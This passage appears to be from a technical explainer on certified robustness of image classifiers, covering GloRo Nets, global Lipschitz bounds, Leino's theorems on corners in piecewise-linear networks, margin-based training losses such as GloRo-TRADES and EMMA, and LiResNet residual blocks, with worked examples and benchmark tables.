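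Local bounds take time and memory because the program has to compute one for each new image and, during training, store one for each image in the batch. On CIFAR-10, BCP took 47.5 seconds per epoch and 12.7 MB per image, while the GloRo Net took 6.9 seconds and 3.6 MB. On Tiny-ImageNet, BCP took 799 seconds and 715 MB, while the GloRo Net took 40 seconds and 10 MB. The GloRo Nets trained for more epochs, so the difference in total time was smaller. On Tiny-ImageNet, training took about 9 hours for the GloRo Net and nearly 23 for BCP.

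Other methods tighten the bound while keeping it global. SeqLip accounts for how the directions that one layer stretches most line up with those of the next, and LipSDP estimates the constant by solving a convex optimisation problem. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) introduces LipLT, a bound that is provably tighter than the plain product of the layers' constants and usable in training. The paper still lists the global constant as a limitation because it can be conservative.

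### What a global bound can certify in principle

Leino and colleagues answered the argument for local bounds with a theorem. A network's steepness away from the data comes from how it was trained, and a different function could make the same predictions on the data without being steep anywhere.

Their Theorem 3 concerns a two-class classifier f with a single output, which predicts one class when f(x) > 0 and the other otherwise. Suppose a local bound certifies every point in a finite set S at radius ε, meaning that |f(x)| is greater than ε times the local Lipschitz constant at x. Then there is another classifier g that makes the same predictions on S and whose global constant K_G certifies every point in S at the same radius, meaning that |g(x)| > εK_G.

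The proof starts with a lemma that if F is ε-locally-robust at x₁ and x₂ but predicts different classes there, the two points are more than 2ε apart. Otherwise their midpoint would lie within ε of both, and F would have to predict both classes at the midpoint.

This leaves enough room between the classes to build g.

1. Divide the input space into Voronoi cells, one for each point of S. The cell of a point p contains every input that is nearer to p than to any other point of S.
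2. Keep only the walls between cells whose points have different predictions. Together these walls form the decision boundary of g.
3. For any input x, let d(x) be its distance to the nearest of these walls.
4. Set g(x) to d(x)/ε or −d(x)/ε, with the sign that f has at the point whose cell contains x.

Moving an input by a distance t changes its distance to the boundary by at most t. If the move takes it to the other side, the straight line between the two points crosses the boundary, so their distances to the boundary add up to at most t. In both cases g changes by at most t/ε, so K_G = 1/ε is a valid global Lipschitz constant.

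It remains to check the points of S. Every point on a wall is equally far from two points of S with different predictions. Those two points are more than 2ε apart, so the wall is more than ε from each of them, and no other point of S is closer to that part of the wall. Hence d(p) > ε for every p in S, and |g(p)| > 1 = εK_G, as required. (The published proof prints ε at this step where the lemma supplies 2ε, and only the larger figure gives the result.)

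For example, in one dimension, let ε = 0.5, and let S contain a negative point at 0, a positive point at 1.2 and another negative point at 3. The walls are at the midpoints, 0.6 and 2.1, and the values of g at the three points are −1.2, 1.2 and −1.8. The global Lipschitz constant is 2, so a certificate requires |g| > 2ε = 1, which holds at all three points.

For more than two classes, g has one output per class. The output for the class of x's cell is d(x)/ε and the others are zero, so the margin constant for every pair of classes is again 1/ε.

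Huster and colleagues had already proved a similar result. If points with different labels are more than c apart, a function with Lipschitz constant 2/c can classify them all correctly and certify them at radius c/2. For 95% of the samples they measured, the nearest image of another class was at least 4.06 away on MNIST and 4.58 away on CIFAR-10. By this measure, certificates at radius 2 are possible for nearly all the images in both data sets. They objected to computing the constant as a product of norms, and Theorem 3 does not resolve that problem.

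### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem proves that g exists as a function, but not that training would find it, that a network of reasonable size could represent it, or that a product of layer norms would come close to its true Lipschitz constant. Leino and colleagues acknowledge the gaps about training and layer norms.

Later work has partly closed the gap about representation. Brau and colleagues review a 2025 proof by Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb that ReLU networks with residual connections and a Lipschitz constant of 1 can approximate any scalar 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region. The two-class g, scaled by ε, is such a function. Since S is finite and the inequalities at its points are strict, a close enough approximation would still certify all of S. The corresponding result for several outputs, which a classifier with many classes would need, is not known.

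The theorem does not show that g generalises to new images. The decision boundary of g is that of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest stored point, and this is a poor way to recognise objects from raw pixels. Huster and colleagues also expect their own construction to generalise badly. The theorem therefore removes one reason to think that global bounds must fail, but measurements are needed to show that they work in practice.

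### How tight the bounds were in 2021

Leino and colleagues estimated the gap between the product of norms and the true global constant. The true constant is unknown, but the change in the margin between any two inputs, divided by the distance between them, is a lower bound on it. They searched for the pair with the highest ratio, starting from 100 random pairs of test images and taking 7,500 gradient steps from each. They also ran a similar search within the ball around each of 100 test images and averaged the resulting lower bounds on the local constant. The table gives the results for the MinMax networks.

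| Data set | Upper bound (product of norms) | Lower bound found by search | Lower as a share of upper | Average local lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (ε = 1.58) | 2.3 | 1.9 | 83% | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.8 | 11.0 | 70% | 3.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 12.5 | 5.9 | 47% | 0.8 |

On MNIST the product is therefore at most about a fifth larger than the true constant. The conventionally trained MNIST network had an upper bound of 54,000 and a lower bound of only 140. Training against the global bound made the constant smaller and the estimate far more accurate.

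The 47% on Tiny-ImageNet is harder to interpret. The search covers more dimensions there and may have missed the steepest pair, in which case the product is tighter than it looks. Leino and colleagues also suggest that they used fewer power-method rounds on the larger data sets, but they list five for every MinMax network, so this could only explain differences among the ReLU networks.

They estimated how much a tight bound would improve VRA on CIFAR-10. Replacing the bound of 15.8 with the lower bound of 11.0 would raise VRA from 58% to 64%. The lower bound cannot support real certificates, but the true constant is at least 11.0, so computing it exactly would add at most about 6 points for this network. The network's accuracy under attack was 69.2%, so a gap of roughly 5 points would remain, due to the difference between global and local steepness or to attacks that PGD missed.

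The last column of the table suggests that local steepness matters. In the construction behind Theorem 3, the local and global constants are the same everywhere, but in the trained networks the average local lower bound was between 6% and 35% of the global upper bound. A good local estimate at test time might therefore still certify more images.

### Corners in the decision boundary

Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, identified a source of looseness that remains even when the Lipschitz constant is exact. Networks with ReLU or MinMax activations are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions and the network is linear on each. Their decision boundaries are made of flat pieces that meet at corners. The points at distance ε from a corner form an arc, but the points where such a network has a given margin form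 straight segments. A Lipschitz certificate at radius ε covers exactly the points whose margin is at least εK, so the edge of the certified region cannot follow the arc.

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and its margin is max(x₁, x₂). It predicts one class where both inputs are negative and the other class elsewhere, so its decision boundary has a right-angled corner at the origin. The margin's Lipschitz constant is exactly 1. At (0.4, 0.4) the margin is 0.4, so the network abstains at ε = 0.5. But the nearest point on the boundary is the corner, 0.57 away, so the prediction is robust at that radius.

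In two dimensions this affects few points. Within the square of side ε next to the corner, where the network always abstains, about 21% of the area is robust. This share rises quickly as more flat pieces meet, to 48% with three perpendicular pieces in three dimensions and 99.8% with ten in ten dimensions. In the ten-dimensional case, some uncertified points are more than three times as far from the boundary as the certificate requires.

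Curved functions do not have this problem. Leino proved that for any decision boundary, the distance to it is a function that has margin constants of 1 and certifies exactly the robust points. This strengthens Theorem 3, which covers only a finite set. The function g in that theorem is also a distance and also curves around corners. Leino also proved that piecewise-linear networks leave some robust points uncertified even with exact local constants.

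A piecewise-linear network can approximate a curve with many short segments, but this takes extra neurons. Leino tested how many with an artificial two-dimensional data set, where the points of one class curve around a right-angled corner so that every point is at least ε from an ideal boundary. Two hidden neurons are enough to represent this boundary with a Lipschitz constant of 1, but not to certify all the points. He used the *gloro* library to train MinMax networks with 2, 20 and 200 hidden neurons at ε = 0.5. The network with 20 neurons had a higher VRA than the two-neuron solution, and only the one with 200 came close to 100%. The smaller networks learned a blunter corner, which leaves fewer robust points uncertified but fits the data less well.

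Leino cautions that a factor of 100 in a toy problem is hard to extrapolate to real images. Still, the experiment suggests that certified networks may have low clean accuracy partly because some of their capacity goes into making the boundary easy to certify. Extra neurons may also help less on new images, because training rounds the margin only at corners close to training points. A test image near another corner may go uncertified even if its prediction is robust. Leino proposes smooth activation functions that, like MinMax, preserve the length of gradients. Randomized smoothing produces curved boundaries without changing the activation function, which may be one reason it certifies more images than the deterministic methods.

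## Training with a class that is never correct

Training a GloRo Net needs only one change to the usual procedure. Classifiers normally learn from one-hot labels, which have a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. Leino and colleagues append a 0 for ⊥, because ⊥ is never the correct answer for a training image, and apply a standard loss to all m + 1 outputs. The loss function in the *gloro* library adds the zeros itself, so the user supplies ordinary labels.

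### Cross-entropy over m + 1 outputs

The standard loss is cross-entropy. A softmax step turns the outputs into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Writing c for the correct class, the loss of a GloRo Net is

L = −log [ exp(f_c) / (Σ_i exp(f_i) + exp(y_⊥)) ].

This is close to zero only when f_c is well above both the other logits and y_⊥, so the network has to classify the image correctly and certify it by some margin.

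The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to any logit is that logit's probability minus its label. A training step therefore raises the correct logit in proportion to 1 − p_c and lowers every other logit in proportion to its probability. The abstain logit has no weights of its own, so training lowers it through the quantities that define it. If the prediction is correct and rival class r determines the abstain logit, then y_⊥ = f_r + εK_cr. This adds p_⊥ to the gradient for the rival's logit f_r and εp_⊥ to the gradient for the margin constant K_cr, which tends to lower both.

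Suppose an image belongs to class A, and the logits for A, B, C and D are 4.0, 2.6, 2.5 and 0.5. Every margin constant is 2.5, and ε is 0.8. The prediction is correct, but its safe radius is 1.4/2.5 = 0.56, which is less than ε. The abstain logit is 2.6 + 2.5 × 0.8 = 4.6, the highest of the five, so the network abstains. The abstain class ⊥ has probability 0.55, and including it raises the cross-entropy loss from 0.41 to 1.20. A gradient descent step raises A's logit, lowers B's logit and lowers the margin constant K_AB, with gradient magnitudes of 0.70, 0.62 and 0.44. All three changes enlarge the safe radius.

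Training reduces K_AB through the weights in the formula K_AB = ‖w_A − w_B‖ · K_h, where K_h is the product of the spectral norms of the layers below the last. A layer's spectral norm depends only on the direction that the layer stretches most, so a gradient step on the norm reduces the stretch in that direction and leaves the others unchanged. Since every image and every pair of classes share K_h, reducing it in response to one image lowers the Lipschitz bounds used to certify all of them.

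Ordinary training does not penalize a large K. If the last layer's weights grow tenfold, the margins and the constants also grow tenfold, and every safe radius stays the same. In the example, this would cut ordinary cross-entropy from 0.41 to about a millionth, but it would raise the GloRo loss from 1.20 to 6.0, because ⊥'s lead over A would grow from 0.6 to 6. At ε = 0.5, where the network certifies the image, the same scaling would lower the GloRo loss from 0.86 to 0.20. Scaling up the logits therefore lowers the GloRo loss only on images that the network already certifies. On the others, the network has to improve the ratio of margin to constant.

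When the network predicts a wrong class j, the abstain logit is set by j's closest rival. If that rival is the correct class c, then y_⊥ = f_c + εK_jc, so pushing down the abstain logit also pushes down f_c. The loss still pushes f_c up overall, but with strength 1 − p_c − p_⊥ instead of 1 − p_c. Training for robustness therefore slows the correction of these mistakes.

### GloRo-TRADES

Leino and colleagues obtained better results with a loss that separates accuracy from robustness. They modelled it on TRADES, a 2019 method of adversarial training that weighs the two goals against each other. Their version is

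L_T = L_CE(f(x), c) + λ · D_KL(f̄(x) ‖ f(x)),

where f̄ is the GloRo Net, f is the underlying network, L_CE is cross-entropy and λ is a number chosen by the user. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. TRADES itself estimates robustness with adversarial perturbations, which may miss the worst case. The GloRo version uses the Lipschitz bound, which may overstate it.

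Read in the usual way, the printed formula gives an infinite divergence, because the underlying network assigns no probability to ⊥. Swapping the two distributions makes the divergence finite. Adding ⊥ to the softmax multiplies the probability of every ordinary class by 1 − p_⊥, so the swapped divergence is −log(1 − p_⊥). In the four-class example this is 0.80, and the full loss is 0.41 + 0.80λ. With λ = 1 the loss is 1.20, the same as the plain GloRo cross-entropy, and the two are equal for every input. A λ above 1 puts more weight on certification than the plain cross-entropy does.

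For their main results, Leino and colleagues fixed λ at 1.2 on CIFAR-10 and at 1.5 on MNIST with the larger radius. On Tiny-ImageNet they raised it from 1.2 to 10 over 800 epochs. They found that if they raised λ gradually, they often didn't need to follow the established practice of raising ε gradually. The *gloro* documentation also recommends starting with a small λ, so that the network learns to be accurate as well as robust.

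The formula suggests one reason to start with a small λ. The second term does not involve the label, so it makes the current prediction more robust even when that prediction is wrong. If the correct class is the closest rival of a wrong prediction, the net upward push on the correct class's logit is proportional to 1 − λp_⊥. With λ = 10, training pushes that logit down once p_⊥ exceeds 0.1, which makes the mistake harder to correct.

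For ReLU networks, Leino and colleagues report results with both losses.

| Data set | ε | Plain cross-entropy: clean | Plain cross-entropy: VRA | GloRo-TRADES: clean | GloRo-TRADES: VRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 98.7% | 94.6% |
| MNIST | 1.58 | 92.9% | 50.1% | 92.8% | 51.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 70.7% | 49.3% | 67.9% | 51.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36/255 | 31.3% | 13.2% | 27.4% | 15.6% |

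GloRo-TRADES improves VRA by about two points on the three harder settings but lowers clean accuracy by 3 to 4 points on the two colour photograph datasets. The Tiny-ImageNet comparison is confounded by training length, because the network with GloRo-TRADES trained for 500 epochs and the other for 250.

### Lipschitz Margin Training

Before GloRo Nets, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) trained networks against a global Lipschitz bound in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. They started from the L√2 certificate from the background section, which certifies an image at radius ε if f_c ≥ f_i + √2·εL for every wrong class i. During training, they add √2·εL to every logit except the correct one and compute the ordinary loss on the result. They estimate L with one round of the power method per training step, which takes about as much computation as adding one image to the batch.

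This method has no extra output. It raises every logit except the labeled class's. Because this requires the label, the raised logits exist only during training, and certifying a new image takes a separate calculation. A GloRo Net computes its extra output, ⊥, from its own prediction and uses it both during and after training.

The two methods also penalise different classes. Lipschitz Margin Training raises every wrong logit by the same amount, however far that class is from being predicted. Leino and colleagues argue that a single abstain logit avoids penalising classes whose decision boundaries are far from the image. Lipschitz Margin Training's √2·εL term is also looser than it needs to be. Tsuzuku and colleagues describe a tighter variant that uses the same margin constants as GloRo Nets, ‖w_c − w_i‖ · L_sub, where L_sub bounds the Lipschitz constant of the layers below the last.

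If ε is extremely large, the best solution under this loss is a constant function, which is perfectly robust but useless as a classifier. To keep training stable, Tsuzuku and colleagues increased ε gradually over the first five epochs. They also multiplied the added amount by a factor α between 0 and 1, which they treated as a constant when computing gradients. For misclassified images, α is zero. For correctly classified images that fall short of the required margin, α is just large enough to make the highest-scoring wrong class tie with the correct class.

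Experiments with Lipschitz Margin Training gave early evidence that training can make a global bound useful. In an ordinary small network, the computed bound was about 40 times the greatest steepness found. Lipschitz Margin Training reduced that ratio to 1.4 and raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02. A 16-layer residual network trained with this method on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, could be certified on more than half of the test images at a radius of 0.029. Its clean accuracy was 96.4%, compared with 98.3% for a network trained with ordinary weight decay, but its accuracy under an attack of length 0.5 was 55.1%, compared with 21.0%.

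Leino and colleagues list VRAs of 40.6% on MNIST at ε = 1.58 and 38.1% on CIFAR-10 for Lipschitz Margin Training, compared with 62.8% and 58.4% for GloRo Nets. They took these figures from other papers, which used different networks and settings, and call them "ball-park figures". The MinMax activation probably explains part of the gap, since GloRo Nets with ReLU reached 51.9% and 51.0%.

### The 2021 results

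Leino and colleagues trained small networks with two to eight convolutional layers and two or three fully connected ones, mostly copying designs from earlier papers to make the comparison direct. They took the VRAs of KW and BCP from the original papers where possible, measured the computing resources each method used on their own machines, and ran PGD themselves where no result existed. They tuned their training settings one at a time instead of searching all combinations, so better settings may exist.

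| Data set | Method | VRA | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (ε = 1.58) | GloRo | 62.8% | 97.0% | 81.9% |
| | BCP | 47.9% | 92.4% | 65.8% |
| | KW | 44.5% | 88.1% | 67.9% |
| | Randomized smoothing | 59.1% | 99.0% | – |
| CIFAR-10 (ε = 36/255) | GloRo | 58.4% | 77.0% | 69.2% |
| | BCP | 51.3% | 65.7% | 60.8% |
| | KW | 50.9% | 60.1% | 56.2% |
| | Randomized smoothing | 64.2% | 74.1% | – |
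| Tiny-ImageNet (ε = 36/255) | GloRo | 22.4% | 35.5% | 32.3% |
| | BCP | 20.1% | 28.8% | 26.6% |
| | Randomized smoothing | 16.9% | 23.4% | – |

KW ran out of memory on Tiny-ImageNet. The VRA of randomized smoothing is probabilistic, as before.

The GloRo Nets had higher clean accuracy and VRA than KW and BCP. An ordinary network of the same design reached 85.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 8.7 points higher than the GloRo Net, and 35.9% on Tiny-ImageNet, 0.4 points higher.

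The GloRo Net's 15-point lead on MNIST is only over KW and BCP. In an appendix, Leino and colleagues also list two methods that build layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1. BCOP, which they discovered only after finishing their work, reached 56.7% on MNIST at the same radius, so the GloRo Net's lead over it is about 6 points. On CIFAR-10, BCOP reached 58.7% and the concurrent Cayley method 59.1%, both slightly above the GloRo Net's 58.4%.

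The GloRo Net had a clearer advantage in certification time. It certified the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in 0.4 seconds, or 0.04 milliseconds per image, while randomized smoothing needed 36,846 seconds, or about 3.7 seconds per image. The differences in training time were smaller. On CIFAR-10 the GloRo Net trained for about 92 minutes in total, compared with 158 minutes for BCP, 8.6 hours for KW and 3.5 minutes for the ordinary network.

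These accuracy figures are now out of date. By 2023, Hu and colleagues had reached a VRA of 66.9% on CIFAR-10 with a larger GloRo Net and no additional training data.

Hu and colleagues list the 2021 CIFAR-10 network at 60.0%, not the 58.4% reported in the 2021 paper. The higher figure also appears on the web page of the *gloro* library, where Leino and colleagues list their best results and note that some may surpass those in the original paper. The page does not explain what they changed. The 2023 table pairs the 60.0% with a clean accuracy of 77.0%, which the 2021 paper reports for the 58.4% network, so the row may mix results from two networks.

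### One rival at a time

The abstain logit is a maximum, so on any training step it depends on a single rival. In the four-class example, B's logit is 2.6 and C's is 2.5, so they are almost equally strong rivals. But because B sets the abstain logit, it receives a downward push of 0.62, while C receives 0.07. If the step lowers B enough, C becomes the closest rival and sets the abstain logit on the next step.

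Hu and colleagues compare this to a game of "whack-a-mole". To measure how often it happens, they counted the training images whose class with the second-highest logit had changed since the previous epoch. During the first 100 epochs, the class changed for more than 30% of images on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, but for only about 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten. The second-highest logit doesn't always identify the class that sets ⊥, because a class with a lower logit but a larger margin constant can set it instead.

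At best, the changes make training slower. At worst, as Hu and colleagues point out, one epoch undoes the work of the one before.

### The EMMA loss

Their remedy, Efficient Margin Maximization (EMMA), pushes back all the rivals at once. For each wrong class i, it first computes the radius within which the correct class is certain to stay ahead of i:

κ_i = (f_c − f_i) / K_ci.

This is the safe-radius formula for one rival, with the correct class in place of the predicted one. EMMA then clips the radius to the range from 0 to ε:

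ε̃_i = min(max(κ_i, 0), ε).

Finally, it raises each wrong logit by ε̃_i·K_ci and computes cross-entropy on the result:

L_EMMA = −log [ exp(f_c) / Σ_i exp(f_i + ε̃_i·K_ci) ],

where the term for the correct class itself is just exp(f_c).

The clipping has three possible effects on a wrong class.

- If f_i is above f_c, κ_i is negative and EMMA adds nothing. For that class the loss is ordinary cross-entropy, and training concentrates on getting the answer right.
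- If f_c is ahead by less than the certificate needs, EMMA adds κ_i·K_ci, which is exactly f_c − f_i. The raised logit ties with the correct one.
- If f_c is far enough ahead, EMMA adds the full εK_ci, and the raised logit is no higher than f_c.

In the example, κ is 0.56 for B, 0.60 for C and 1.40 for D. At ε = 0.8, the clipped radii are 0.56, 0.60 and 0.80. These radii raise the logits of B and C to 4.0, the same as A's, and D's to 0.5 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.5. The loss is 1.17.

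The gradient computation has to treat ε̃_i as a constant. Otherwise the loss would contain f_B + ((f_A − f_B)/K_AB)·K_AB, which simplifies to f_A, so the step could not change B's logit or K_AB. With ε̃_B fixed at 0.56, the term is f_B + 0.56·K_AB, and the step lowers both B's logit and K_AB.

The table compares the gradients of three losses in this example. The fixed-margin loss always raises every wrong logit by the full εK_ci, like Lipschitz Margin Training with margin constants. The last two rows show the safe radius after one step of size 0.6, assuming the logits and constants can change independently. In a real network, they all depend on the same weights.

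| | GloRo cross-entropy | Fixed margin | EMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward push on A's logit | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Downward push on B's logit | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Downward push on C's logit | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Downward push on D's logit | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Downward push on K_AB | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Downward push on K_AC | 0 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Safe radius before the step | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
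| Safe radius after the step | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Class that limits the new radius | C | B | B |

After the GloRo step, C, not B, now limits the radius, which is 0.78, just short of the required 0.8. EMMA brings both classes past 0.8 in the same step.

The fixed-margin loss enlarges the radius even more in this example. But it also adds the full amount on images that the network barely classifies correctly or gets wrong, which puts strong pressure on the constants. EMMA's push on K_ci is proportional to ε̃_i, so it almost vanishes when the correct class is only slightly ahead. Hu and colleagues write that networks trained with a fixed margin needed weaker data augmentation (random alterations of the training images) or a smaller training radius to fit the data. This led to overfitting, with a larger gap between clean accuracy and VRA and worse results overall. They give no figures for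 this comparison.

EMMA resembles the stabilised version of Lipschitz Margin Training. Both scale the added amount to the network's current lead, and both treat that scale as a constant when computing the gradient. Lipschitz Margin Training uses a single factor for all classes, set by the closest rival, so only that rival reaches a tie with the correct class. EMMA gives each class its own radius, and so returns to penalising every wrong class. Leino and colleagues had counted this as a weakness of Lipschitz Margin Training, but EMMA penalises distant classes only slightly, with a push of 0.07 on D in the example.

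The EMMA loss does not include the abstain class ⊥. Computing the loss requires the correct label, so the network cannot use it to decide whether to answer on a new image. After training, the network computes the abstain logit from its predicted class with the usual formula, and the guarantee is the same as for any other GloRo Net.

### Training beyond the test radius

Hu and colleagues also change ε during training. At epoch t of T, the training radius is

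ε_train = (min(2t/T, 1) × 1.9 + 0.1) · ε.

The training radius starts at a tenth of the test radius ε, increases steadily to 2ε at the halfway point of training, and stays there. In an 800-epoch run, it passes ε at about epoch 190. For ε = 36/255, the final training radius is about 0.28.

A training radius of 2ε is much larger than those of the 2021 networks, which trained at most at 1.5 times the test radius and sometimes at the test radius itself. The larger radius presumably allows for the smaller margins that new images tend to have compared with training images. The EMMA clip uses the training radius as its upper limit, so in the second half of training an image receives the full penalty for a class only once the network could certify it against that class at 2ε. Certification still uses the original ε.

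### What EMMA gained

To compare the GloRo-TRADES and EMMA losses, Hu and colleagues trained a plain convolutional network and a LiResNet, their design with linear residual blocks, under each loss. Both networks had 12 blocks with 256 channels and otherwise identical settings, and ε was 36/255.

| Network | Data set | Classes | GloRo-TRADES: clean | GloRo-TRADES: VRA | EMMA: clean | EMMA: VRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
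| Convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 71.7% | 58.8% | 72.5% | 59.2% |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-100 | 100 | 53.4% | 34.0% | 50.6% | 35.0% |
| Convolutional | Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 42.2% | 26.6% | 40.0% | 27.4% |
| LiResNet | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 79.6% | 66.2% | 80.4% | 66.3% |
| LiResNet | CIFAR-100 | 100 | 57.8% | 37.3% | 54.2% | 37.8% |
| LiResNet | Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 45.8% | 28.8% | 43.6% | 30.0% |

The paper gives the last entry as 30.3% in its main text and 30.0% in its appendix, so the gain on Tiny-ImageNet is either 1.5 or 1.2 points.

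EMMA raised VRA slightly in all six comparisons. The LiResNet's gain grows with the number of classes, as the whack-a-mole explanation predicts, but its 0.1-point gain on CIFAR-10 is too small to interpret without a measure of the variation between runs. The convolutional network's gains of 0.4, 1.0 and 0.8 points are less regular. The architecture mattered more than the loss, since the LiResNet outperformed the convolutional network by about 7 points on CIFAR-10 under either loss.

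On the data sets with 100 and 200 classes, EMMA reduced clean accuracy by 2 to 4 points, but the networks certified a larger share of their correct predictions. On Tiny-ImageNet, the LiResNet trained with GloRo-TRADES certified 63% of its correct predictions, and the one trained with EMMA certified about 69%. A separate test on subsets of ImageNet confirmed that having more classes remained a serious difficulty even with EMMA.

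The experiment compares EMMA only with GloRo-TRADES, so it cannot separate the benefit of pushing back all rival classes at once from the benefit of the clipped radius.

### Margin losses when the constant is fixed

Many certified networks, such as those using BCOP or Cayley, consist of layers that each have a Lipschitz constant of 1 by construction. Because this constant is fixed, the loss can improve their certificates only by enlarging the margins. According to *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (2021), ordinary cross-entropy does this poorly because it is not designed to maximise the margin.

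The size of the logits is one reason. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 needs a margin of only √2 × 36/255, or about 0.20, to certify an image at the usual radius of 36/255. With two classes, softmax turns a lead of 0.20 into a probability of 55%, so the cross-entropy loss is only slightly lower for an image that just reaches this margin than for one whose logits are tied. A GloRo Net avoids this problem because its logits can grow with its Lipschitz constants.

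Brau and colleagues review the losses that address it. The hinge loss is L√2·ε minus the margin, or zero if that is negative, so it has no effect once the network can certify the image. A smoother version subtracts a fixed amount from the correct logit before computing cross-entropy. This is equivalent to Lipschitz Margin Training, because adding the same amount to all the other logits gives the same softmax output. A later extension divides the logits by a temperature, which magnifies small differences. With two classes, a temperature of 0.05 turns a lead of 0.20 into a lead of 4 and raises the leading class's probability to 98%. Brau and colleagues credit this extension with higher certified accuracy at large radii.

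*Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* instead subtracts a multiple of the certified radius from the loss, so a larger radius lowers the loss. The first version also applied this term to misclassified images, whose margins are negative. The penalty on them was so strong that the certified radii of correctly classified images stayed small. The final version applies the term only to positive margins. EMMA's lower clip works in much the same way, since it requires no robustness against a class until the correct class scores higher than it.

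*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) argues that rewarding margins has a limit, because networks with a small Lipschitz constant have too little capacity to achieve large margins on all their training images. It bases this on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can fit random labels. Lower complexity raises the level that the average margin loss on the training set is unlikely to fall below, and no choice of loss function removes this limit for a given family of networks.

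## Linear residual blocks and the step to ImageNet

If the family of networks limits the margins, a larger family can raise the limit. The standard way to enlarge an ordinary image classifier is to add layers, with residual connections to keep the deep network trainable. Certified networks had gained little from added layers or residual connections. According to *Scaling-up Diverse Orthogonal Convolutional Networks with a Paraunitary Framework* (2021), Lipschitz networks had stayed shallow and typically had no residual connections. Several groups that tried residual networks got a lower VRA on CIFAR-10 than with plain convolutional networks.

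In *Scaling in Depth*, the first version of the paper that introduced EMMA, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) traced this failure to the loose Lipschitz bound on residual blocks. They redesigned the block to make the bound tight. They believe the resulting network, LiResNet (linear residual network), produced the first deterministic certificates on ImageNet.

### Why 1 + K_g is loose

A residual block adds its input to the output of a few layers:

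r(x) = x + g(x).

The x term is the skip path, and g is the branch, usually two or three convolutions with activations between them. Luo and colleagues explain that the skip path keeps gradients stable as they pass back through many layers, so residual networks can be much deeper than plain ones before training degrades.

Let K_g be the Lipschitz constant of the branch. The usual bound for the block, which *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) derives, takes two steps:

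‖r(x) − r(x′)‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖ + ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + K_g) · ‖x − x′‖.

The first step is an equality only if the changes on the skip path and the branch point in the same direction, and the second only if the branch stretches this particular change by its full K_g. The block therefore reaches 1 + K_g only if the change that the branch stretches most also keeps its direction through the branch. If the branch turns that change by a right angle, the block stretches it by √(1 + K_g²), which is about 1.41 instead of 2 when K_g = 1.

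Hu and colleagues think the worst case is unlikely in practice, because two random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. Trained weights are not random, so this is only a plausibility argument.

A small excess in each block becomes a large one in a deep network because the bounds multiply. *Deterministic Certification to Adversarial Attacks via Bernstein Polynomial Approximation* (2020) points out that if every branch has a constant of 1, the usual bound doubles at every skip connection. After 12 blocks it is 4,096. Training can lower the bound only by shrinking the branches. To keep it below 10 over 12 blocks, each K_g must be about 0.21 or less, and a block with such a weak branch does little more than copy its input.

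### Two bounds on a small matrix

For a linear branch g(x) = Mx, the whole block is the matrix I + M, where I is the identity matrix. Its exact Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm ‖I + M‖. The table compares this constant with the usual bound for three 2 × 2 branches, each with spectral norm 0.8. The last two columns give the product of each bound over 12 identical blocks.

| Rows of M | 1 + ‖M‖ | ‖I + M‖ | 12 blocks, usual bound | 12 blocks, exact norms |
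|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.2) | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1,157 | 1,157 |
| (0, −0.8) and (0.8, 0) | 1.8 | 1.28 | 1,157 | 19.5 |
| (−0.8, 0) and (0, 0.2) | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1,157 | 8.9 |

The branch in the first row stretches the vector (1, 0) most and leaves it pointing the same way, so the usual bound is exact. In the second row, the branch turns every vector by 90 degrees. In the third, the branch reverses (1, 0), so the skip path and the branch nearly cancel and the block shrinks that vector to (0.2, 0). The block stretches (0, 1) most, by a factor of 1.2.

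If the margin's Lipschitz constant came entirely from 12 blocks of the third kind, a prediction with a margin of 1 would have a certified radius of 0.0009 when calculated with the usual bound and 0.11 when calculated with the exact norms.

### Folding the skip path into the convolution

The LiResNet block removes the activation from the branch and leaves a single convolution:

r(x) = x + Conv(x).

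Both terms are linear, so their sum is too, and it is also a convolution. Copying the input is a 3 × 3 convolution whose kernel has a 1 at the central position wherever a channel connects to itself, and zeros everywhere else. Adding this kernel to that of Conv gives a merged kernel for the whole block. A 3 × 3 convolution with n input and n output channels has 9n² weights, so in a block with 256 channels, merging adds 1 to 256 of the 589,824 weights.

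The program then runs the power method on the merged convolution, as it would for any other linear layer, so it doesn't have to combine a separate Lipschitz constant for the branch with the skip path's constant of 1.

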